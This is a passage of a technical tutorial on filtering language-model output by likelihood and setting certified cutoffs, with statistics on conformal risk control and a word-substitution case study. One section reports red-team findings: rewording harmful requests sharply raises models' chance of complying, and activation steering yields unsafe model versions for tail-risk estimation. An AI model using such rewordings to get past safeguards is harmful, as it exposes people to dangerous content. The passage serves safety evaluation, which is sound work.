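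Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy called selective sampling, which discards any text above the turning point and favours probable text below it. The method did poorly against ordinary decoding methods, but this comparison tested the whole procedure, so it doesn't show whether the upper cutoff was useful by itself.

### Text near its expected information

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offer an explanation for the turning point. In information theory, the information in a text $y$ is $-\log q(y\mid x)$, where $q$ is the model's probability and $x$ the request. Improbable text carries more information. The average over everything the model might write is the entropy, $H(x)$. Their expected-information hypothesis holds that people find text natural when its information is close to this average:

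$$\left|-\log q(y\mid x)-H(x)\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

Text with much more information is hard to follow, and text with much less is dull.

The experiment used stories from GPT-2 medium and news summaries from BART. The entropy for each request was estimated from 100 random samples. Five people rated each of more than 3,000 texts, some written by humans and the rest generated with several decoding methods. Texts whose negative log-probability was within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings than texts outside that range, and the best-rated texts fell inside it more often than random samples did. The worst-rated stories were mostly too probable, whereas a low-likelihood filter relies on bad text being improbable. The pattern held after dividing by length. However, the texts included output from greedy decoding and beam search, so more of them were overly probable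 than would be expected from a system that samples at random.

The hypothesis suggests scoring a text by its distance from the entropy, in either direction. But the entropy differs between requests, because a question with one right answer has far fewer plausible responses than "write a story". Estimating it with 100 extra samples per request would make the filter require much more computation. A fixed pair of cutoffs is an approximation that avoids this extra sampling, but it makes sense only when the requests are similar.

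Training a model on human preferences adds a complication if its untrained predecessor supplies the score. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the standard formula for the ideal result of such training:

$$\log q_+(y)=\log p(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z.$$

Here $p$ is the model before preference training, $q_+$ is the model after it, $r$ is a reward representing human approval, and $\beta$ and $Z$ are constants. Over a large collection of samples from $q_+$, the average of the left-hand side is close to a fixed value, so a collection with a higher average $\log p$ must have a lower average reward. Tan and colleagues found this trade-off in publicly available models. Because the trade-off applies to averages over collections, it doesn't show that a single reply with a high $\log p$ is worse than others in the same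 collection. They also observed Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups differs from the trend within them.

### Does the trap persist in newer models?

Models better than GPT-2, which dates from 2019, may still fail to give bad text low probability. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that even a perfect model can have a bad text as its single most probable output. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally common good translations, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contain one of 10 equally common bad outputs instead. Each bad output has probability $\varepsilon/10$ and each good one $(1-\varepsilon)/20$, so the most probable output is good as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one third. Now suppose the task is to write an abstract for a scientific paper, with $2^{100}$ good versions and the same 10 bad outputs. Then $\varepsilon$ would have to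 stay below about $8\times10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a bad output would be the most probable text, although users would almost never see it.

Likelihood works better in the opposite case. If each word in a good 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error, nearly every sample contains errors. But the errors vary so much that any particular misspelt story is less probable than a clean one.

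A likelihood filter should therefore catch harm that takes many different forms, such as scattered wrong words, but it will tend to miss harm that takes the same form every time, such as an empty reply, a copied prompt or, by extension, a popular slogan or misconception.

Yoshida and colleagues searched for the single most probable reply from LLaMA-7B, a base model without instruction training, and found that it was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. In two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the most probable reply was still empty for 16% of prompts (Alpaca) and 7.7% (Guanaco). When LLaMA's most probable reply was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with one answer.

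More recent models still give repetitive text high probability. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered models from the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families towards or away from given topics, using prompts, fine-tuning and direct changes to their internal activations. They used one language model to measure the perplexity of the results and another to grade their fluency. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between average perplexity and average fluency was zero. Text that kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" had low perplexity, as did plenty of fluent text. Some original phrasing, such as a sound "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", had high perplexity.

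Changing a model's activations causes much more repetition than normal use does, so a filter on an unmodified model would probably do better than this. Correlations between averages also don't show how well perplexity ranks a single model's outputs. Macocco and colleagues found that the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, is a useful alternative to perplexity. It had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency and takes almost no computation. An operator worried about loops can therefore measure repetition directly and use the likelihood score for other purposes.

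### A proof that confident mistakes exist

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that certain models must make mistakes that hardly affect perplexity. The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, provided that their method of encoding word positions meets a technical condition, as most current methods do. The model must copy a string of zeros and ones, and it always picks the more probable bit. The theorem also assumes that the model can correctly copy every opening stretch of some infinite string, with each correct bit more probable than one half by a fixed margin.

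The proof turns a correct copy into a wrong one:

1. Take a long string of $N$ bits that the model copies correctly and confidently.
2. Flip one bit. The new string differs from the old one in only $1/N$ of its positions.
3. By an earlier theorem, two inputs of equal length that differ in a small enough fraction of positions, and end in the same symbol, lead to almost the same output probabilities.
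4. For large $N$, the model therefore writes the old string when asked to copy the new one, and gets one bit wrong.
5. Perplexity averages over all $N$ bits. The correct answer now contains one improbable bit, but its effect on the average shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows.

Suppose each string has 1,000 bits and the model gives each bit of the old string a probability of 0.999. The correct copy of the new string has one bit with probability 0.001, so its average log-probability is about −0.008, compared with about −0.001 for the old string.

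The problem is worse for a filter because it scores the text the model actually wrote. Every bit in the wrong copy has a probability of about 0.999, so a text can be wrong even when its total and average log-likelihood are high and none of its tokens is improbable.

Veličković and colleagues tested the effect on a small model trained to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. They compared strings of 0s with strings of 0s that ended in a 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two kinds of string got closer. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes tried to end its answer early.

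The theorem proves only that such inputs exist, not how common they are, and most mistakes may still score low. It also doesn't cover toxic or dangerous text. With random sampling instead of greedy decoding, the argument works only if the model would rarely depart from its most likely output anywhere in the string. The theorem is a warning for operators who need a guarantee of no errors, but those who can accept errors in 10% of requests still have to measure how well likelihood ranks errors below correct outputs. The most worrying practical cases are probably near-copies of familiar text, such as a standard contract with one unusual figure, where a model might restate the usual figure with high likelihood.

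### Toxic text after toxic prompts

Whether a model assigns toxic text a lower or higher likelihood than non-toxic text can depend on the prompt. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) generated text with GPT-2 Large and the 1.6-billion-parameter model CTRL from 5,000 ordinary story prompts and 5,000 highly toxic ones. They used Perspective API to identify toxic text.

After ordinary prompts, toxic words were mostly in the low-probability tail. Toxicity stayed low when sampling was limited to the most probable tokens, and rose only once those tokens held more than about 90% of the probability for GPT-2, or 80% for CTRL. After toxic prompts, toxic words were among the most probable continuations, so limiting sampling to fewer of the top tokens made the text more toxic. Beam search made it more toxic still.

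The reversal was modest for small token sets. After toxic prompts, GPT-2's average toxicity was 49.2 out of 100 when sampling was limited to the 10 most probable tokens and 47.0 when it was limited to the top 40. After ordinary prompts, it was about 21 in both cases, so the prompt affected toxicity far more than the size of the token set did.

A likelihood filter and a restriction to probable tokens both favour probable text, so a filter should also help after ordinary prompts and do harm after toxic ones. This is an inference, since Xu and colleagues did not rank whole outputs by likelihood. It fits with the method Ngo and colleagues used to clean training data, which works because a hateful document makes a hateful phrase more probable.

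Recent evidence suggests that the reversal persists in some settings. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that toxic prompts drew toxic replies with high probability from all the models it covers, while non-toxic prompts generally drew non-toxic replies. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) added toxic language to test questions and treated wrong answers as the harm. On sets of school science and maths questions, more toxic wording was associated with lower accuracy but also with lower perplexity, so a likelihood filter would have become more lenient as the answers got worse. A third set showed no significant link with perplexity. Entropy, unlike perplexity, rose with toxicity, which is the right direction for a filter.

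Safety training can make low likelihood a sign of harm again, because it makes a refusal the most probable reply to a dangerous request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained models and had another model judge the answers. The table compares one greedy answer per request with 10,000 random samples.

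| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in seven models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. At a temperature of 2.0, which makes improbable tokens more likely to come up than at lower settings, the models still refused, on average, 91.9% of the requests they had refused under greedy decoding. When the greedy answer was harmless and not a refusal, only 0.7–1.4% of the samples were harmful.

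So for these models, harmful answers as a group are usually improbable, but a filter needs each harmful answer to score low. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting to comply with a dangerous request, and then writes 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. The average log-probability is −0.14 and the sum is −28. A harmless reply of 200 tokens at 0.85 has an average of −0.16 and a sum of −32.5, so the dangerous answer scores higher on both measures even though its opening is improbable. Howard and colleagues point to earlier work showing that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, so scoring only the opening may be worth testing for this type of harm.

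Even that would fail once a prompt makes compliance probable. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to break the safeguards. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the chance rose from 0.02% to 45%. A successful jailbreak presumably goes further and makes the harmful answer the most probable one. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) finds that a model can refuse while still assigning substantial probability to harmful continuations, so a single refusal doesn't prove that harmful answers are improbable.

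### Where likelihood still ranks errors

The evidence against filtering by likelihood comes largely from extreme cases: the most probable text a model can produce, mixtures of very different decoding methods, and prompts that push the model towards harm. A filter for one narrow task handles much less varied text. In the ratings Zhang and colleagues collected, quality rose with likelihood over the range that contains more than 99.5% of ordinary samples.

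Much of the bad text among the most probable outputs also comes from length. Yoshida and colleagues excluded empty replies by searching for the most probable output of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, from a translation model and a small story model. Once the length allowed a full sentence, the results were nearly always fluent, and the translations were relevant to the source.

Likelihood should work best when a request has only a few acceptable answers, because a good answer then gets a large share of the probability and a low score suggests an error. The multiple-choice tests by Saeed and colleagues fit this description, and there the score ranked even a small model's mistakes fairly well. Likelihood also works better on familiar data. When Veličković and colleagues followed a small model through training, perplexity tracked accuracy closely on strings of familiar length but did not track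 it on much longer ones. Even in a narrow task, some types of error can score well, as grammatical errors did for the small Japanese model of Hayakawa and colleagues.

### When to stop, and when to use two cutoffs

No single AUC is good enough for every filter, but the band plot gives a firm limit. The harmful share among released outputs is an average of the rates in the released bands, so it can't be lower than the rate in the best band. In the invented example that rate is 5%, and no choice of cutoffs between the bands could deliver a harmful share of 3%. The following rule covers the main cases:

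- Stop if the best band has a higher harmful rate than the harmful share the operator can accept, or if reaching that share would leave too little coverage to be useful.
- Stop if the AUC for a serious type of harm is clearly below 0.5, even when the pooled AUC looks good, and use a score that judges the content, such as a guard model's verdict token.
- If the AUC is near 0.5 and the plot is flat, try another likelihood score once, for example the least probable token, and then stop.
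- If the harmful rate falls steadily as the score rises, use an ordinary cutoff.
- If the rate falls and then clearly rises again, consider a second, upper cutoff.

Before adding an upper cutoff, the operator should read the outputs with the highest likelihood. If they are loops or empty replies, a repetition check or a minimum length will remove them while discarding fewer good, predictable answers. An upper cutoff makes more sense when simple checks like these can't identify the harmful high-likelihood outputs, and when the system uses greedy decoding or beam search. Under random sampling, there may be too few outputs in that range to matter. At the rate Zhang and colleagues found, 1,000 labelled samples would contain fewer than five beyond the turning point. The operator would have to label extra outputs from the top of the range to see whether harm really rises there, then choose both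 cutoffs on one half of the labels and check them on the other.

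## Setting the cutoff for a target harmful rate

Once the operator knows that harm gets rarer as the score rises, setting a cutoff is mostly a matter of counting:

1. Fix the denominator: all requests for an overall harmful rate, or released outputs only for a harmful share.
2. Collect and label unfiltered outputs as in the ranking test, using requests drawn at random from the intended use.
3. Sort the outputs by score.
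4. Find the loosest cutoff that meets the target on these labels.
5. Tighten it to allow for sampling error.
6. Check the tightened cutoff on fresh labelled outputs that played no part in choosing it.

Here is an invented sample of 100 requests to the reading aid, 30 of which produced a harmful substitution.

| Cutoff | Released | Harmful and released | Overall harmful rate | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
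| −3.0 | 20 | 3 | 3% | 15% |
| −4.0 | 40 | 4 | 4% | 10% |
| −5.0 | 55 | 9 | 9% | 16% |
| −5.2 | 58 | 10 | 10% | 17% |
| −6.0 | 72 | 14 | 14% | 19% |
| No filter | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |

If the target is an overall harmful rate of 10%, step 4 gives a cutoff of −5.2. But another 100 requests might easily have produced 7 or 13 harmful releases at that cutoff. How much to tighten the cutoff depends on what the operator wants to promise about the harmful rate.

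### A promise about the average

Conformal risk control is a method for keeping the expected rate of harm at or below a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, state it for any bounded measure of harm that can only fall as the rule gets stricter. With yes/no labels, it picks the loosest cutoff that satisfies

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled requests, $k$ is the number that end in a harmful release, and $\alpha$ is the target. For 100 requests and a 10% target, $k+1$ can be at most 10.1, so the rule allows 9 harmful releases. In the table it selects −5.0.

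To see why this works, put the 100 labelled requests and the next user's request into one pile of 101. The extra 1 in the formula assumes the worst about the new request, that it ends in a harmful release. Even then, at most 10 of the 101 do. If the labelled requests are a random sample of the intended use, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 101, so its chance of ending in harm is at most 10/101, or 9.9%. (Strictly, this describes a cutoff chosen with the new request's label included. The actual cutoff is the same or tighter, and tightening a cutoff never adds to the overall harmful rate.)

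The guarantee holds on average over all the samples of 100 that the operator might have drawn. For any one sample, the true rate can be above or below 10%. A formula in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the spread of the true rate across samples. With 100 labels, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, and about 45% of samples give a cutoff with a true rate above 10%. With 1,000 labels, the true rate is usually between 8% and 12%, but it still exceeds 10% nearly half the time.

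### A promise about one cutoff

An operator with a single filter probably cares more about that filter than about the average. The Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact confidence limit for a proportion, is designed for this case. Suppose the true overall harmful rate at some cutoff were 10%. The chance of finding at most $k$ harmful releases among $n$ requests would be

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,0.1^{\,j}\,0.9^{\,n-j}.$$

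For 100 requests, this probability is 2.4% when $k=4$ and 5.8% when $k=5$. At 95% confidence it must be no more than 5%, so the operator can accept 4 harmful releases but not 5. The corresponding upper limits on the true rate are 8.9% for 4 harmful releases and 10.2% for 5. In the table, this rule selects a cutoff of −4.0, which gives 40% coverage, compared with 55% under conformal risk control.

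The bound applies to a cutoff fixed before anyone looks at the labels, but the procedure above uses the labels to choose one. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, prove that the bound still holds for the overall harmful rate if the operator starts from the strictest cutoff, loosens it step by step, and stops before the first one that fails. The search can end on a cutoff with a true rate above 10% only if the cutoff with a true rate of exactly 10% also passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening, however many cutoffs the operator tries.

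Bates and colleagues advise always using the exact binomial calculation for yes/no labels. The simpler Hoeffding bound adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ to the observed rate, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. With 100 requests and $\delta=0.05$, this term is 12 percentage points, so no cutoff could meet a 10% target, even with no harmful releases.

The next table compares the two promises for a 10% target.

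| Labelled requests | Harmful releases allowed, conformal risk control | Harmful releases allowed, Clopper–Pearson at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 (9.0%) | 4 (4.0%) |
| 300 | 29 (9.7%) | 21 (7.0%) |
| 1,000 | 99 (9.9%) | 84 (8.4%) |

Rabanser and Papernot give the sampling error in a cutoff as on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the Clopper–Pearson margin takes roughly four times as many labels. The margin for conformal risk control shrinks faster, but its guarantee is weaker because it limits only the average harmful rate across calibrations. That could reasonably suit a company that calibrates hundreds of separate filters and cares about the total harm from all of them. A clinic with one chatbot should use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is stricter.

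Step 6 is also subject to sampling error. A filter with a true rate of 7% will produce more than 10 harmful releases in a fresh sample of 100 about 9% of the time. It is sensible to compute a Clopper–Pearson bound on the fresh sample, since the cutoff is fixed before that sample is drawn. If the check fails and the operator adjusts the cutoff, the next check needs new labels.

Both guarantees apply to harm as the labels define it. *C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies upper limits on the safety risk of generated text, but it relies on a guard model to classify text as risky. If that guard missed a fifth of the harmful text and raised no false alarms, a certified rate of 8% would correspond to a true rate of 10%. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets cutoffs on several scores, so an operator can limit harmfulness and uncertainty together. The statistical methods therefore apply to harmful text, provided somebody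 has checked the labels.

### When the target is a harmful share

Tightening a cutoff never raises the overall harmful rate, but it can raise the harmful share, as it does between −4.0 and −3.0 in the invented sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues prove that their rule can miss its target by almost any amount if tightening the cutoff can raise the quantity being controlled.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows what can still be promised. The first step is to turn the share into an average over all requests. Let $h=1$ if an output is harmful and $r=1$ if the filter releases it. The harmful share is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the average of

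$$\ell = hr-\alpha r+\alpha$$

is at most $\alpha$. With a 10% target, each harmful release adds 0.9 to the total and each harmless release subtracts 0.1, so nine harmless releases pay for one harmful one. A stricter cutoff can withhold the harmless outputs that were doing the paying.

An older fix is to give each output the worst value it would have under the current cutoff or any stricter one, so that its value never rises as the cutoff gets stricter. This is useless for the harmful share, because harmless releases no longer count in a cutoff's favor when a stricter cutoff would have withheld them. No cutoff can then pass, and the filter withholds everything. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a milder version that applies the same correction to the average instead of to each output, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

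Angelopoulos instead measures how stable the cutoff is. Remove one labelled example, choose the cutoff again, and count how many places it moves in the sorted list. Let $K$ be the largest such move over all the examples. The average of $\ell$ then exceeds the target by at most

$$\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}.$$

Resampling the calibration set gives an estimate of $E[K]$. With a 10% target, an $E[K]$ of 5 and 1,001 examples in the denominator, the excess is 0.9 percentage points. Angelopoulos adds this same excess to the target to limit the error share, but converting the average back into a share requires dividing the excess by coverage. At 50% coverage, the limit on the harmful share would be 11.8%, not 10.9%.

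The cutoff is stable when the score ranks texts well by harmfulness, because the harmful share crosses the target only once, and sharply. If the score ranks them poorly and the share stays near the target (say, 10%) over a long stretch of the list, a single label can move the cutoff a long way.

A Clopper–Pearson bound also works for the harmful share, with the number of released outputs as $n$. A stricter cutoff releases fewer outputs, so the sample is smaller. At −4.0, 4 of the 40 released outputs (10%) are harmful, but the upper limit on the true share is about 21%. No cutoff in that table of 100 requests has enough data behind it to support a promise of 10%.

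### Trying many cutoffs on one sample

The search from strict to loose was safe for the overall harmful rate because the operator could wrongly accept a bad cutoff at only one point. With the harmful share, any bad cutoff could pass because of a lucky sample. An operator who computes 100 bounds at 95% confidence and keeps the loosest cutoff that passes therefore has more than a 5% chance of choosing a bad one. The chance is well below the 99% that 100 independent tests would give, since neighbouring cutoffs release mostly the same outputs, but it can't be calculated from the bound alone.

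*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a cutoff as a multiple testing problem. For each candidate cutoff, the operator tests the hypothesis that the harmful rate exceeds the target, and may use the cutoff only if that hypothesis is rejected. Two standard corrections keep the chance of any false rejection to at most 5%. The Bonferroni correction tests each cutoff at 5% divided by the number of cutoffs. Fixed-sequence testing tests the cutoffs in an order decided beforehand, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first hypothesis it cannot reject.

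Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, had earlier reduced the cost of Bonferroni by testing fewer cutoffs. Their method repeatedly halves the range in which the best cutoff could lie, so 500 labelled examples require only 9 tests. Suppose an operator has labelled 500 requests, wants a harmful share of at most 10% with 95% confidence, and is considering a cutoff that releases 300 outputs:

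| How the operator chooses the cutoff | Chance of failure allowed per test | Harmful outputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff, fixed in advance | 5% | 21 of 300 |
| Fixed sequence, strict to loose | 5% | 21 of 300, and every stricter cutoff tested must pass too |
| Repeated halving, 9 tests | 0.56% | 17 of 300 |
| Choose on one half, test once on the other | 5% | 8 of 150 |
| 100 cutoffs with Bonferroni | 0.05% | 13 of 300 |

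Fixed-sequence testing looks like the best search method here, but it can fail at the start. A very strict cutoff releases too few outputs to pass even if all of them are harmless. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues therefore left out every cutoff that released fewer than 25 outputs in their image-classification test. A likelihood filter may also fail at the strict end because loops and other bad text can have the highest scores. If they do, the first test fails and the search stops before it reaches the good cutoffs. *Learn then Test* allows several starting points if the operator fixes them in advance and divides the 5% among them.

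Splitting the sample does slightly worse than repeated halving in this example (a 5.3% observed share against 5.7%), but it is the hardest method to get wrong. The operator can use the first half in any way, including to compare scores or add an upper cutoff, because only one rule is tested on the second half.

With enough labels, all these margins become small. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, to set a cutoff so that, with 99.9% confidence, at most 1% of a classifier's answers would be wrong. On about 5,000 other images, the classifier answered 78.6% of the time, and 0.92% of its answers were wrong.

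### How many labels a rare harm needs

The best possible result for an operator is a sample with no harmful releases. If the true rate were $\alpha$, this would happen with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$, and 95% confidence requires that to be at most 5%:

| Target | Outputs needed with no harm | Outputs needed with one harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| One in a thousand | 2,995 | about 4,700 |

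The middle column is approximately 3 divided by the target. The outputs counted are all labelled requests if the target is an overall harmful rate, but only the released outputs if it is a harmful share. Certifying a harmful share of one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 released outputs with none harmful, or about 6,000 labelled requests at 50% coverage.

For rarer harms, simple counting gets too expensive. Importance sampling reduces the work by generating harmful outputs deliberately and then correcting for how unlikely they were. Angell and colleagues did this with an unsafe version of the model they wanted to test. They computed the difference between the model's average internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, and added a multiple of it while the model was writing. For a request $x$, they sampled $m$ outputs $y_i$ from the unsafe version $q$ and estimated the chance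 of harm from the original model $p$ as

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to a request once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives the same answers half the time. Of 500 samples, about 250 are harmful, each with a weight of around 0.0002, and the estimate comes to 0.0001. Sampling 500 outputs from the original model would most likely have produced no harmful ones at all.

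In tests, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and the method needed 10–20 times fewer samples than brute force. The weights vary less if the unsafe version writes only the opening and the original model takes over, because the two probabilities are then identical for every later token and cancel out.

Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of a model without a filter, but their method also works with a filter if an output counts only when it is harmful and scores above the cutoff. The weights already require $\log p(y_i\mid x)$, which is the summed log-probability score, so a filter that uses this score adds no computation. The estimate is a harmful-release rate for one request. To get an overall rate, the operator has to average over a random sample of requests, and the sample can still miss the few requests that carry most of the risk.

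The estimate also depends on the unsafe version producing the same kinds of harmful answers as the original model. If it rarely produces one of them, a few hundred samples may contain none of that kind, and the estimate will usually be too low, with nothing in the samples to reveal the error. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but that many samples can't confirm rates much below one in 10,000. Importance sampling also doesn't come with a Clopper–Pearson bound, because the weighted values are no longer yes/no counts. Given these limits, an operator should treat the result as a good estimate rather than a guaranteed limit on the harmful rate.

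### How often a certified cutoff misses in practice

Salem and colleagues tested certified cutoffs on language models under several conditions, including data that matched the calibration set. They measured wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, not harmful text, so their results show how the cutoffs behave statistically but not whether likelihood separates toxic or dangerous replies from safe ones.

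The three models were Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The main test set was ARC Challenge, which has 1,172 four-option school science questions. A question's score was the log-probability of the option the model chose, after rescaling the option probabilities to sum to one. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among the questions answered, with 95% confidence. This error rate corresponds to a harmful share.

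They split the questions at random into two halves of 586. On the first half they tried 100 cutoffs and kept the loosest one whose Clopper–Pearson limit was at most 10%. On the second half they measured the error rate, and they repeated the whole process 500 times. (They call this conformal risk control, but it is the promise about one cutoff, not the one about the average.)

| Model | Errors with no filter | Coverage with the cutoff | Average errors among answers | Splits with more than 10% errors |
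|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9.4% |

The average error was well below 10% for every model, but the error exceeded the target in 9–11% of the splits, where Salem and colleagues had intended at most 5%. Changing the score made little difference. With seven scores for Qwen3-4B, including entropy and a trained combination of several scores, between 10.0% and 11.2% of the splits exceeded the target.

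On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B got more than 56% of the questions wrong. No useful cutoff passed, so the models abstained.

HG-CRC, the method Salem and colleagues propose, sets separate cutoffs for easy, medium and hard questions as well as one for all questions. It uses separate cutoffs because an average can hide a badly served group. A 10% error rate, for example, could mean that 90% of users get no errors and the other 10% get only errors. HG-CRC exceeded the overall target in none of the 500 splits for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and in 3% for Gemma-3-4B. But coverage fell to 48% for the first two models and 8% for Gemma-3-4B. When Salem and colleagues tightened a single cutoff until the model answered as many questions as it did with HG-CRC, that cutoff protected the worst-served difficulty group about as well. Most of the improvement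 therefore came from answering fewer questions, although HG-CRC finds a safe coverage level automatically.

The small calibration sets don't explain the 9–11%, although Salem and colleagues say they do, by making the Clopper–Pearson limit loose. A loose limit is further above the observed error rate than necessary, so it leads to stricter cutoffs and fewer misses. The limit is also valid at any sample size, provided the cutoff is fixed in advance.

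Two other causes are more plausible. One is the repeated selection described above. They kept the loosest of 100 cutoffs with no correction, and the share of wrong answers can rise and fall as the cutoff moves, so the true miss rate can exceed 5%.

The other is noise in the test half. The guarantee is about the true error rate, but Salem and colleagues counted a miss whenever the *measured* error on about 586 questions exceeded 10%. Let $\sigma$ be the standard error of the rate measured on one half. A cutoff that only just passes has a measured error about $1.645\sigma$ below the target on the calibration half. The difference between the two halves has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, because both are noisy. The chance that the test half comes out above the target is then about

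$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx 12\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. So even a cutoff that kept its 5% promise exactly would appear to miss in about 12% of splits.

This can explain the whole result without any effect from repeated selection, but it doesn't rule one out, because the calculation is approximate and real cutoffs move in steps that leave some of the margin unused. When Salem and colleagues halved the permitted chance of failure to 2.5%, Qwen3-4B exceeded the target in 5.4% of splits, while the same calculation predicts about 8%. The 500 splits also reuse the same 1,172 questions, so they give less information than 500 new samples would.

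A much larger test set would separate the two causes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues calibrated on 5,000 examples and tested on 45,000 in their image-classification experiment. With that ratio, a true miss rate of 5% would be measured as about 6%, and a much higher rate would suggest a problem with how the operator chose the cutoff.

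## A worked case: harmful word substitutions in five languages

Salem and colleagues defined harm as picking a wrong answer from a list. Hayakawa and colleagues instead put a cutoff on words that a model writes freely, and had people judge whether those words would do harm. They used the same score and the same 10% target for 20 systems in English, Spanish, Catalan, German and Japanese. Some of the resulting filters were very useful, but at least one left readers with more bad substitutions than good ones.

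### The systems and the labels

Each test item is a sentence with one hard word marked, for which several people had already suggested simpler words. The system has to return a single replacement. Hayakawa and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, both with five worked examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning them separately for each language on 30,000 substitutions written by a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. Gemma had produced 60,000 substitutions for each language, and they kept the half with the higher log-probabilities, so they had already filtered the training data by likelihood, without using labels.

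They then sorted the outputs for 100 sentences per language into three groups:

- *Beneficial*: one of the human contributors had suggested the word, or the annotator found nothing wrong with it.
- *Unchanged*: the model returned the original word.
- *Harmful*: the word is ungrammatical, changes the meaning, is harder than the original, or makes no sense.

For "an ingenious alphabet", the annotators' guide accepts "innovative" and rejects "innovatively", "anonymous" and "simple".

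The score is again the summed log-probability. The AUC compares beneficial with harmful outputs and leaves out the unchanged ones. The second measure is the rate of beneficial substitutions that remains when the cutoff limits harmful ones to 10% of all requests.

### The same target in Spanish and Japanese

The table shows results for the fine-tuned models. The last column is the harmful share, calculated here as a share of beneficial and harmful substitutions combined. It excludes unchanged words because they don't alter the sentence.

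| Language and model | Beneficial, no filter | Harmful, no filter | AUC | Beneficial at 10% harm | Harmful share at 10% harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Qwen | 63% | 27% | 0.71 | 46% | 18% |
| English, Llama | 61% | 20% | 0.80 | 54% | 16% |
| Spanish, Qwen | 63% | 19% | 0.85 | 61% | 14% |
| Spanish, Llama | 56% | 21% | 0.80 | 50% | 17% |
| Catalan, Qwen | 38% | 49% | 0.90 | 34% | 23% |
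| Catalan, Llama | 46% | 42% | 0.81 | 36% | 22% |
| German, Qwen | 38% | 51% | 0.72 | 16% | 38% |
| German, Llama | 35% | 55% | 0.74 | 16% | 38% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 21% | 73% | 0.80 | 13% | 43% |
| Japanese, Llama | 28% | 67% | 0.85 | 19% | 34% |

The best case is Qwen in Spanish, where the filter cuts harm from 19% to 10% and benefit only from 63% to 61%, removing nine harmful substitutions for every two good ones. For the same model in Japanese, it cuts harm from 73% to 10% and benefit from 21% to 13%. Both systems meet the target, but about 43% of the remaining substitutions are harmful in Japanese (10 out of 23), compared with about 14% in Spanish (10 out of 71).

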